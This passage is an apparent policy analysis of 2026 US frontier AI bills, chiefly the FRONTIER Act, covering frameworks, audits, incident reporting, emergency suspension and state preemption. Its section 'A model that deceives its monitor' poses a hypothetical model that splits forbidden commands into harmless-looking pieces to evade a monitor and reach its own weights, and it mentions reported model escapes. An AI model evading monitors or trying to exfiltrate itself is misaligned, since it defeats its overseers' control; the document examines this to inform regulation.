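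Cost is the weakest objection for the companies these laws cover. A $1 million audit would take 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest developer that Illinois requires to have one. For an IVO client that just meets the federal spending test, two assessments a year at $5 million each would add about 0.3 per cent to its average yearly spending on AI development. These prices are guesses, but they would have to be at least ten times too low to change the conclusion. Staff time may matter more, especially if the same engineers must answer questions from both a compliance auditor and an IVO. The two jobs overlap because the IVO also has to determine whether the developer followed its framework. Neither clause prevents one firm from doing both.

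### Should the government do it first?

The government could carry out the adequacy assessments itself, at least until private assessors have a track record. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, is the obvious candidate. Its staff don't depend on developers for contracts. Federal experts can also use classified knowledge of weapons, which a private firm may lack, to tell whether a model's answer is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. An official who has assessed several models would also be better able to decide whether an IVO's plan is adequate. Under the July text, the Under Secretary would have to judge the first plans before any IVO had completed a licensed assessment.

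However, government salaries are far below those at the leading laboratories, and a single public assessor could delay assessments or repeat the same mistake with every company. Competing licensed firms could try different methods and recruit more freely. A sensible compromise would have federal staff assess the risks that involve weapons and state secrets, and leave governance and ordinary security to private firms. The July text partly provides for this, since officials could demand the unredacted report and its supporting materials. But to repeat a test, the Under Secretary would have to order another assessment from an IVO.

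Federal assessors would also answer to an administration that has its own AI agenda and that called Utah's framework bill unfixable in February 2026. Private assessors would still face some of that pressure, because a political appointee would grant and revoke their licences.

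## What would the bills in the US House require?

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers throughout the United States to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Illinois has already enacted these requirements, but the federal bill would also have an official set the minimum that every framework must contain. A second House proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would also require frameworks, but its sponsors have so far released only an outline and a discussion draft.

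### From the June draft to the July bill

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan's 269-page draft of 4 June 2026. Besides frontier models, the draft covered the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. DLA Piper lists twelve earlier bills that the draft drew on. Roll Call (2026) reported that the draft would also have extended through fiscal 2035 a 2015 law on sharing cyber-threat information.

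Three of the draft's 45 sections contained its main rules on catastrophic risk. Section 111 required frameworks, model reports and incident reports, Section 112 set up the licensed assessors, and Section 113 protected whistleblowers. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), CAISI would have run the system with $100 million a year. Sections 111 and 112 would have expired after three years.

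Seven weeks later, six representatives, three from each party, introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill. One of them, Scott Peters, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the draft. Another, Erin Houchin, noted that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. Both statements appear in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

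The July bill is stricter than the draft in several ways. Its duties have no expiry date, the deadline for incident reports falls from 15 days to 72 hours, and the Secretary of Commerce gains the power to suspend a dangerous model. But the bill leaves out the draft's whistleblower section and its money for CAISI. It gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whose only funding under the bill is fees to cover the cost of registration.

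### What developers would have to publish and report

The framework clause of the U.S. House of Representatives bill lists nine subjects, most of which also appear in the Illinois act. It has no separate item on managing the risks of internal use, although a developer must explain how it decides whether to use a model internally. It also has no separate item on applying safeguards, although two items refer to "such mitigation" as if there were one. The bill's definition of a framework probably covers safeguards, because it includes protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". On each subject, the developer must give "information relating to how" it proceeds, which is at least as loose as California's term "approaches".

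Every frontier developer, large or not, would have to publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, much as in Illinois. The report would have to cover any catastrophic risk assessments made under the developer's framework, so a smaller developer with no framework could leave that part nearly empty.

The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model "is deployed" that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Releasing the weights is one example. Read literally, the definition leaves out further training that makes a model more capable without changing how customers access it. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications and could try to address this omission in them.

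A developer that releases a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons could postpone publishing the report, as long as the Under Secretary gets it by the time of that release. In a case like Mythos, officials would learn about the model before the public.

Developers could redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or their "risk-prevention mechanisms". The last ground is worryingly broad, because a company's safeguards are risk-prevention mechanisms, and they are what most readers of a framework want to know about. The developer would have to justify each redaction, and the Under Secretary could set standards for the justifications. But the bill has no procedure for overruling redactions in a framework, although it has one for redactions in reports by licensed assessors.

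Every three months, large developers would send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. They could follow another schedule only if the Under Secretary agreed, whereas in Illinois a developer may set any reasonable schedule itself.

The companies would also have to register. A privately held company would have to name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company would have to name only owners of 50 per cent or more. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the registered companies. The bill would require the list to omit their contact details, but not their owners' names.

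| Duty | Which developers | When it starts | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | On enactment, since the bill gives no later date | $1 million a day |
| Incident reports | All frontier developers | When the Under Secretary opens a reporting channel, due within 180 days | $1 million a day |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large | As for incident reports | $1 million a day |
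| Write, publish and follow a framework | Large | One year after enactment, or 90 days after first qualifying if later | $1 million a day |
| Registration | Large | As for the framework | $10,000 a day |
| Obeying an emergency order | Any developer that receives one | On enactment | $10 million a day |

Large developers would also need a yearly compliance audit, and very large ones a licensed assessor.

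The daily penalties make the federal bill much more expensive to violate than the Illinois act. A large developer that published its framework 90 days late could owe up to $90 million, while Illinois caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. The US attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the federal reports. A federal suit would pause a state suit over the same violations.

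Either could also ask a court for an injunction requiring compliance. This could matter more than the fines, because if a developer's framework ruled out releasing a model above a certain threshold, a court could forbid the release instead of fining the developer afterwards.

### Who decides what a framework must contain?

The three state laws set the subjects a framework must cover but let the company decide nearly everything it writes about them. Bullock gives xAI's framework as an example. He writes that it complies with California's law but describes the company's practices only in cursory and general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

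The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to issue regulations "establishing minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" within 180 days. The regulations would have to cover every subject listed in the bill and could cover others. The Under Secretary would have to publish a proposal and consider public comments before issuing the rules, and then review them at least once a year. If the rules came out on time, developers would have about six months to write frameworks that met them.

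The June draft already let the Commerce Department regulate the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of frameworks and model reports. The July bill makes this regulation mandatory for frameworks but seems to narrow the power for model reports, where the Under Secretary may regulate only "approaches, formats, and procedures".

The invented developer from the discussion of audits had only one test for biological weapons, a set of 200 multiple-choice questions. Its framework would satisfy the state laws on this point because it describes a threshold and a test. A federal rule could require developers to test models with search tools and repeated attempts, or to state thresholds precisely enough that an outsider can tell when a model has crossed one. The company would still write its own framework, but it could not choose a test it was almost certain to pass or later weaken the framework below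 the federal minimum.

It is less clear whether the Under Secretary could also set the thresholds. Requiring every framework to name a threshold for biological weapons would regulate the document, whereas banning the release of any model above a particular score would set a safety standard for the model itself. The phrase "minimum requirements" doesn't clearly exclude such a ban. But Bullock notes, in discussing the June draft's audit rules, that courts have recently been sceptical when agencies read their powers broadly, so a company would have a good chance of defeating the ban. Congress should specify whether the Under Secretary may set safety standards for models or only requirements for the frameworks.

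There is also a gap in enforcement. The penalties apply to violations of Section 4, which lists what a framework must contain. Section 3 grants the power to set minimum requirements, but Section 4 does not expressly tell developers to meet them. A court would probably read the two sections together, since the regulations would otherwise be pointless. But a company facing a $1 million daily penalty for a framework that falls short of the minimum requirements would surely argue that the penalties don't cover them. Adding a phrase to Section 4 that requires developers to meet them would prevent this dispute.

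The value of the power depends on who uses it. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill does not require Senate confirmation. Bullock notes that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Bullock still thinks the legal authority is worth creating now, because a later official may want to use it and regulatory expertise takes years to build. That seems right, but a reluctant official could meet the 180-day deadline with rules that merely repeat the statute, which would leave frameworks no better than they are under state law.

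Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation calls the bill the most promising proposal to date because it has licensed assessors judge each very large developer's framework instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law. The federal minimum and the licensed assessors can work together if the minimum stays fairly general. A more detailed minimum would leave assessors less room to accept a better method that the rules do not cover. Developers in the middle tier do not need a licensed assessor, so the federal minimum would be the only outside standard for what their frameworks contain.

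### The power to suspend a model

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) calls this risk the "predicate for emergency orders", and the bill defines it as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Almost any material risk that exists today is "present", so the literal definition is broader than "imminent" suggests. A court would probably require real urgency, but the sponsors could easily write that requirement into the bill.

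The Secretary would begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary found there was no time. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The orders would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless the Secretary decided otherwise. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

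Like the injunction in Michigan's bill, an order would not depend on a breach of the company's own framework, but it would be available only in an emergency. The July bill does not give the government a comparable order against a company just because its framework is bad.

Section 8 would also restrain the government, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. On 12 June 2026 the administration had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock criticised the legal basis as improvised and possibly questionable, and said the company had no due process. The bill would set deadlines and require written reasons and a hearing. An administration could still try to avoid Section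 8 by giving a different reason for a restriction, such as foreign access to a sensitive technology.

### A model that deceives its monitor

Suppose a large developer is using an unreleased model to write software, and nobody is testing the model for deception. A separate program reads the model's commands and blocks dangerous ones. On Monday an engineer notices odd entries in the logs. By 3 p.m. on Wednesday, the safety team has confirmed that the model split forbidden commands into harmless-looking pieces forty times while trying to reach the servers that hold its weights.

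The developer first has to decide whether this is a critical safety incident. The bill treats deception much as Illinois does, so the answer depends on whether the model's behaviour demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. That is fairly easy to show here because of the attempt to reach the weights. If the model had only hidden some failed software tests, the developer could reasonably have concluded that it did not have to report the incident.

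The incident might also count as "loss of control", which the bill does not define. That category requires no evidence of higher catastrophic risk and makes no exception for tests, so it would be the natural category for the escape that Houchin described. The federal bill is broader than the Illinois act here because it does not require a death or injury.

The 72 hours run from the point of reasonable belief, as in Illinois. If the developer reached that point at 3 p.m. on Wednesday, the report is due by 3 p.m. on Saturday. The government might argue that Monday's log entries were enough to form a reasonable belief, which would bring the deadline forward to Thursday. A company could gain time by investigating slowly, but it would be taking a risk with a model that was still running. The 24-hour deadline for alerting law enforcement applies only to an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

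The report would only have to give the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and anything else the Under Secretary requires by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review it but would have no power under the bill to demand the logs or question the engineer. For a very large developer, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment by a licensed assessor, who would have access to the logs and the engineer. For any other developer, officials would have to rely mostly on what the company chose to tell them. State attorneys general who had opted in would also receive the report. The public would see only anonymised totals in a yearly report, the first due by 1 January 2028.

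The developer must also follow its own framework. If the framework requires the developer to suspend any model that evades monitoring, and the developer keeps such a model running for ten days, the penalty could reach $10 million. Sending the incident report five days late could add $5 million. But if the framework commits the developer only to a "proportionate response", the first penalty becomes almost impossible to impose. The Under Secretary could prevent this by setting a minimum requirement that every framework state who can suspend a model and how long they have to decide.

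If the monitor had stopped the model at its first forbidden command, the developer might not have had to report the attempt. The model would not have reached the weights or escaped control, and a single clumsy attempt might not demonstrate a materially higher risk. Yet failed attempts are useful warnings, because the next model may hide its commands better.

### The proposals of November

Trahan's revisions of 19 November 2026 address that gap by bringing near misses into the bill. They would also create an Office of AI Security and add corrective orders. Under the July text, when an assessor finds a framework inadequate, the government has no option between bad publicity and an emergency suspension. An order to correct the fault would provide one. How useful these orders would be depends on details such as who may issue them, on what evidence, and how a company can appeal.

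On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, with civil penalties for violations and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

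The sponsors turned the outline into a discussion draft within about two weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the draft with the revised FRONTIER Act and with the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill by Adam Schiff. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe FRONTIER as the least prescriptive of the three. The MONITOR Act has the strictest release rule, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

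### Too weak or too heavy?

DLA Piper reported that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance as written, mainly because of its effect on state laws. He also found that it did not say clearly what would happen to a developer with inadequate safeguards, and that its whistleblower section protected only people who reported violations of federal law. An employee who disclosed a serious but legal danger would have had no protection. The July bill has no whistleblower section. The engineer who found the disguised commands could report them to the Under Secretary as a member of the public, but the bill would not stop the company from firing her for it.

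In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for legislation that would require independent audits and have the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. The letter does not mention the FRONTIER Act, but the bill's July text clearly meets the demand for audits. It only partly meets the demand for government standards, because officials would set minimum requirements for a company's documents but perhaps not for its models.

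The main argument that the bill is too heavy concerns Section 8. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chose, would also decide whether the Secretary's own order was justified. A company could lose its main product for 45 days because of a mistake, or because an administration wanted to punish it. The need for speed justifies letting the order take effect at once, but not restricting court review for six weeks. Congress could allow a court to hear an urgent challenge while the order stayed in force.

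Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, defended the bill against the charge of overregulation, saying that it covered only a "handful of companies" and spared smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". The framework and audit requirements are limited in that way, but the rules on model reports, incident reports and emergency orders apply to any developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue. So does the penalty of up to $1 million a day. Few startups can afford to train a model that large, but one that did would face the same maximum daily penalty as the richest laboratory. The bill should probably give courts factors for scaling the penalty to the company's size or the seriousness of the violation, but it currently has none.

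### Where the texts stand

The Great American AI Act remains a discussion draft. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced, and the bill's U.S. House of Representatives record showed no further action by early September. Suhas Subramanyam, one of its Democratic sponsors, had called for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. After OpenAI's system broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, he also wanted to add language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). On 16 September, Trahan and Beyer pressed House leaders to act immediately, according to the title of *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori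 Trahan, 2026).

Two months later, the two Democrats were backing separate proposals. Beyer said in November that he and his co-sponsors were still seeking advice on the text of the SAFE AI Act, in coordination with the responsible committees. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then will lapse.

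## Why has Congress passed nothing, and would a federal law override the states?

Congress had passed no law requiring safety frameworks by early December 2026. President Trump opposed new restrictions on AI companies, no bill had enough support for a floor vote, and the legislators who wanted a federal law disagreed about how far it should override the states.

Most of the federal proposals would give AI companies relief from state laws in exchange for accepting federal duties. According to Bullock, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that would preempt state AI laws, and Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos. Obernolte accepted real duties for developers in exchange for a broad limit on state law. This bargain gives each party reasons both to support a bill and to reject it.

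### From a moratorium to a federal floor

The first proposal offered no federal duties in exchange for overriding state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. Laws that apply to everybody, such as those against fraud, would have stayed in force, but Bullock writes that the moratorium would have replaced the AI laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the clause.

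Obernolte and Trahan's draft of June 2026 shortened the ban to three years and limited it to state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defined development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI. A document from Trahan's office, quoted by Roll Call, described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

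Some commentators thought the clause would displace little besides those three laws. Bullock doubts that a court would read it so narrowly, because judges applying similar clauses have often looked at a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses in a way that federal law did not let states do. A state ban on selling chatbots trained without a particular safeguard could be preempted for the same reason.

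On this reading, the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly many state laws on children's chatbots. Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces only the state duties it replaces with federal ones.

The FRONTIER Act of July seems closer to that idea. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes it as a "uniform national standard for transparency, auditing, and reporting of catastrophic risk". A uniform standard limits how much more states can require, as well as how much less, since stricter state rules would also make it less uniform. In mid-September, however, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described the two sponsors' measure as the June draft did, as a three-year override of state laws on AI development. That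 override would be broader than the sponsors' description suggests, though temporary.

The U.S. House of Representatives text would also override state law by extending licensed assessors' immunity to state claims. Victims of wilful misconduct would have to bring a federal claim in federal court.

The November revisions moved to a federal floor, a minimum that leaves stricter state laws in force. Representative Jacobs also presented her SAFE AI Act as a floor.

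### What would remain of the Illinois law?

Illinois's SB 315 is a useful test because it imposes the most duties of the three state laws. The table shows the most likely result for each duty under each proposal. For the moratorium, it assumes SB 315 already existed.

| Duty in SB 315 | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, as its sponsors describe it | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
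| Framework | Suspended | Displaced | Displaced | Survives |
| Yearly audit | Suspended | Displaced | Displaced | Survives |
| Report on each new model | Suspended | Probably displaced | Displaced | Survives |
| Incident reports | Suspended | Unclear for released models | Displaced | Survives |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Suspended | Probably displaced | Displaced | Survives |
| Whistleblower protection | Suspended | Unclear | Probably survives | Survives |
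| Disclosure statement and fees | Suspended | Partly displaced | Unclear | Survives |

The June draft would clearly have displaced the framework duty, which mostly concerns how a company tests a model and decides whether to release it. It would also have displaced the audit requirement, because the audit checks the framework. Its effect on incident reports is less clear. Illinois could argue that it may still require a report when a released model escapes its developer's control, because that happens after deployment. The state could also argue that a rule against firing whistleblowers does not regulate model development, although Trahan's office said that whistleblower standards belonged at the federal level.

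If the draft had become law on 1 February 2027, the freeze would have lasted until 1 February 2030. The Illinois framework and audit duties, which start in January 2028, would therefore have had no effect for their first 25 months. The main federal duties would also have expired after three years, so the Illinois duties would presumably have taken effect at that point, unless Congress had renewed the federal scheme.

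Whistleblower protection has a better chance of surviving the FRONTIER Act, because the July text has no whistleblower section and the sponsors' description of the standard does not mention the subject. The right to report violations of SB 315 would cover little if most of that law's duties had no force. But an engineer in Illinois would still be protected from dismissal for reporting a catastrophic danger, which the federal bill would not guarantee.

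A uniform standard could also leave some companies with no duty to write a safety framework. For example, a large retailer that trained a single very large model would need a framework in Illinois but might spend too little on AI for the FRONTIER Act to require one. It would then have no such duty if the federal standard also displaced state law for that retailer.

SB 315 treats a federal rule as equivalent only if its audits are equally strict. That condition would not protect the act from preemption, because Congress can override a state law without the state's consent. It would matter if Congress set a minimum standard that states could exceed. Illinois could then reasonably decide that the narrower compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act's July text was not strict enough, and a company would need to meet both the federal and state requirements.

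Even under a uniform standard, state attorneys general who had opted in could sue over violations of the federal rules. They would normally have to first notify the US attorney general, who could then join the case. Illinois would gain the much larger federal penalties but lose control over what the rules require.

### One national rule or freedom for the states?

Obernolte and Trahan argued in a joint article, quoted by DLA Piper, that AI risks "don't stop at state lines". They are right, and this is a good reason to have a federal law. But it is a weaker reason to stop states from adding to that law, since a Texas resident loses little when Illinois makes a developer hire an auditor.

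Representative Peters, another sponsor, warned of a "fifty-state patchwork". There is little sign of one for frameworks, since a single document can satisfy all three state laws. The patchwork argument is stronger for audits and model evaluations. If Massachusetts enacts its Senate text, a developer will need yearly audits in two states and regular outside evaluations in one of them. Ten more states with slightly different schedules could keep a company's safety staff busy answering the same questions repeatedly.

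Bullock makes the best case for a national rule, which is that the federal government has far more staff, money and regulatory experience than any state. SB 315 gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for audits, whereas the Commerce Department could set minimum standards and take away licences. Bullock also wants the government to start building expertise now, because it may need to regulate much more dangerous systems within a few years. These arguments support creating a federal system, but Bullock himself does not think they justify broad preemption.

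Supporters of letting states pass their own laws point out that three states have enacted framework mandates and Congress has enacted none. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His organisation and 19 other groups, ranging from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to senators asking them not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards" (ARI, 2026).

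Bullock worries even more about laws that states have not written yet. The three existing laws were meant as a foundation. As models become more capable, legislators may pass measures in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have had no chance in 2026, and preemption would block those too. Limiting preemption to three years would reduce this danger but not remove it, because AI can change a great deal in that time and Congress could extend the limit.

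A fair reply is that state freedom mostly means freedom for large states. A developer will not build a separate model for each state, so California can in effect set rules for people in Ohio, who cannot vote there. OpenAI's strategy of reverse federalism depends on this. Congress represents everyone the models affect, so a national rule would have more democratic legitimacy if Congress passed one.

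One-to-one preemption would resolve much of the companies' complaint without creating a gap, provided that each state duty lapsed only once an equally strict federal duty was in force. The July text gives developers a year after enactment to publish a framework, so if preemption began at enactment, companies would have no legal duty to follow one in the meantime. One-to-one preemption would still stop states from improving on the duties Congress had copied. People who expect the federal rules to be weak or to become outdated therefore have good reason to prefer a federal floor.

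### What the White House has done without Congress

The administration has tried to limit state AI laws without a preemption statute. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with an existing federal statute or the Constitution.

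Opponents could argue that a state law places an excessive burden on trade between states. That argument would be hard to win against SB 315, which treats developers from Illinois and elsewhere alike. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A free speech claim might be stronger, since a law requiring safety frameworks makes companies publish statements about the dangers of their own products.

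In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress for a national AI framework that would preempt state laws the administration considered burdensome. But it had been sceptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Most Democrats disliked preemption, and the White House was resisting the requirements that might have won their votes.

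Mythos softened this position for a while. Bullock describes officials talking about balancing innovation and safety, and even considering compulsory licences for frontier models, like those the Food and Drug Administration gives for medicines. Around the start of June, Trump signed an order for voluntary government reviews of new models before release, led by the National Security Agency. The reviews cover a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They could give officials better information than a published framework does, because the agency's experts would examine the model itself. But developers can decline, and the reviews don't cover how a company handles the risks of biological weapons or loss of control.

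By September, Trump was calling the AI danger a "hoax" and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could "self-police". The Speaker largely controls which bills the House votes on, so Johnson's position made the FRONTIER Act very unlikely to pass before the elections, regardless of its preemption clause.

White House opposition can stop a state bill, as it did in Utah, without ending the sponsor's career. The Utah bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator and will join the Utah Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One local election is weak evidence of what voters think about AI, but it may make other Republican legislators less afraid to sponsor similar bills.

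### The Senate talks

The most serious negotiations of the autumn were in the Senate and involved John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The talks had an advantage over the House bill because Thune could schedule a vote and Cruz could hold a committee markup. Thune and Klobuchar had also worked together on an AI accountability bill that the Commerce Committee approved in the previous Congress.

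The three senators published no text of their bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. According to that report, the bill would impose a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

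The House's FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend a model only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. The Senate idea went further by letting the federal government stop an unsafe model before release. It would be a much better trade for supporters of strict regulation if the final text kept this power strong and the override of state laws narrow, but both points were still undecided.

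*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* described the public concerns of Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, who was not part of the negotiations. She opposed a light-touch approach, wanted independent testing, and rejected preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

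The negotiators also disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Some Republicans wanted industry to take the lead. Thom Tillis rejected Trump's description of the danger as a hoax, but thought companies should first agree on how to regulate themselves and Congress could then turn some of those rules into law.

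The Senate was also short of time. Cruz had cancelled a markup planned before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. In mid-September John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote in the weeks left before the elections. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz told them there was no bipartisan agreement yet and any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November elections and the start of the new Congress.

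Preemption therefore only partly explains the failure. It made the House sponsors' work harder, and Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) found Democrats split in June between compromise and sweeping regulation. But even senators willing to override state laws could not agree on the federal rules to replace them. Legislators also had several other bipartisan bills to choose from. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models, and Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted every powerful model to have a kill switch.

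Cruz also blocked a bill in September that would have created an AI Safety Board. AI companies signed a voluntary accord the same day. An accord can take effect at once, without 60 votes in the Senate, but a company that breaks or leaves it faces no legal penalty. The Seoul commitments of 2024 also carry no legal penalty. In its letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation made the same point about the laboratories' recent promises of transparency, saying they go only as far as the companies allow.

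In October Cantwell presented her own outline of a law on catastrophic AI risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The elections were at most five weeks away, so neither plan could realistically become law soon, but both showed what Democrats might pursue with a majority.

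### How a duty of care differs from a framework mandate

A framework mandate makes a company write down its precautions and follow them, while a duty of care requires reasonable precautions whether or not they are written down. US senators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

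Suppose a developer's framework promises to test each model for dangerous biological knowledge, but only in English. A model passes the test, and a terrorist later gets that knowledge from it by asking in French. The developer followed its framework, so it did not break the state laws' requirement to do so. Under a duty of care, the government could argue that any reasonable developer would have tested in other languages.

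American courts often decide whether a precaution was reasonable with a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. In simplified form, a company should take a precaution if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

The $10 million safeguard from the discussion of audits would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion, so a developer that skipped it would fail Hand's test by a wide margin. But the model might pass the FRONTIER Act's test for licensed assessors without the safeguard.

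The duty of care is thus more demanding, and it grows stricter as the industry learns. It is also much less certain than following a published framework, where a company at least knows what it has promised. The probabilities are guesses, and a developer may not know what counts as reasonable until an official or a judge decides, possibly after a disaster has made the danger look obvious. Officials could also differ widely, with some demanding endless proof and others accepting almost anything.

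Frameworks and a federal duty of care work best together. Frameworks let a regulator compare developers, and if most of them already take a precaution, it is hard for the one that doesn't to call it unreasonable. A duty of care would remove the incentive to promise little, since a company could no longer defend itself by saying it had followed a weak framework. The duty would not need to override state framework laws, because a company can publish a framework for Illinois and still owe reasonable care under federal law.

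### The new majorities

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. This should make broad preemption less likely, because the party that has objected to it most will lead the committees and schedule their hearings and markups. Cantwell would normally be next in line to chair the Commerce Committee. She may be open to a bargain, since she objected to overriding the states in exchange for a weak standard but did not rule out doing so for a strong one.

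Democrats will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the state patchwork to continue but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The patchwork could continue alongside a federal standard that set only a minimum, because that would leave the state laws in place.

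Members of both parties are preparing for the new term. Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran are starting a House caucus on AI safety, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Democratic Senator Elissa Slotkin has proposed a joint House and Senate committee modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. It could gather expertise now spread across several committees, but it would take time to set up.

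Public opinion favours some kind of law. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. The question was so broad that people who wanted guardrails could still disagree about what a bill should contain, so the poll is weak evidence of whether they want federal law to override state laws. Thomas Massie, a Republican who is leaving the House, doubts that Congress will act, because technology companies fund so many politicians.

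Cruz's lame-duck session has so far produced more planning than legislation. By 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) was reporting what Democrats intended to do about AI next year. Republicans control both chambers only until 3 January, so those who want to override state laws have a reason to settle before then, while Democrats who want a federal floor have little to gain from doing so.

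## What laws have AI companies proposed?

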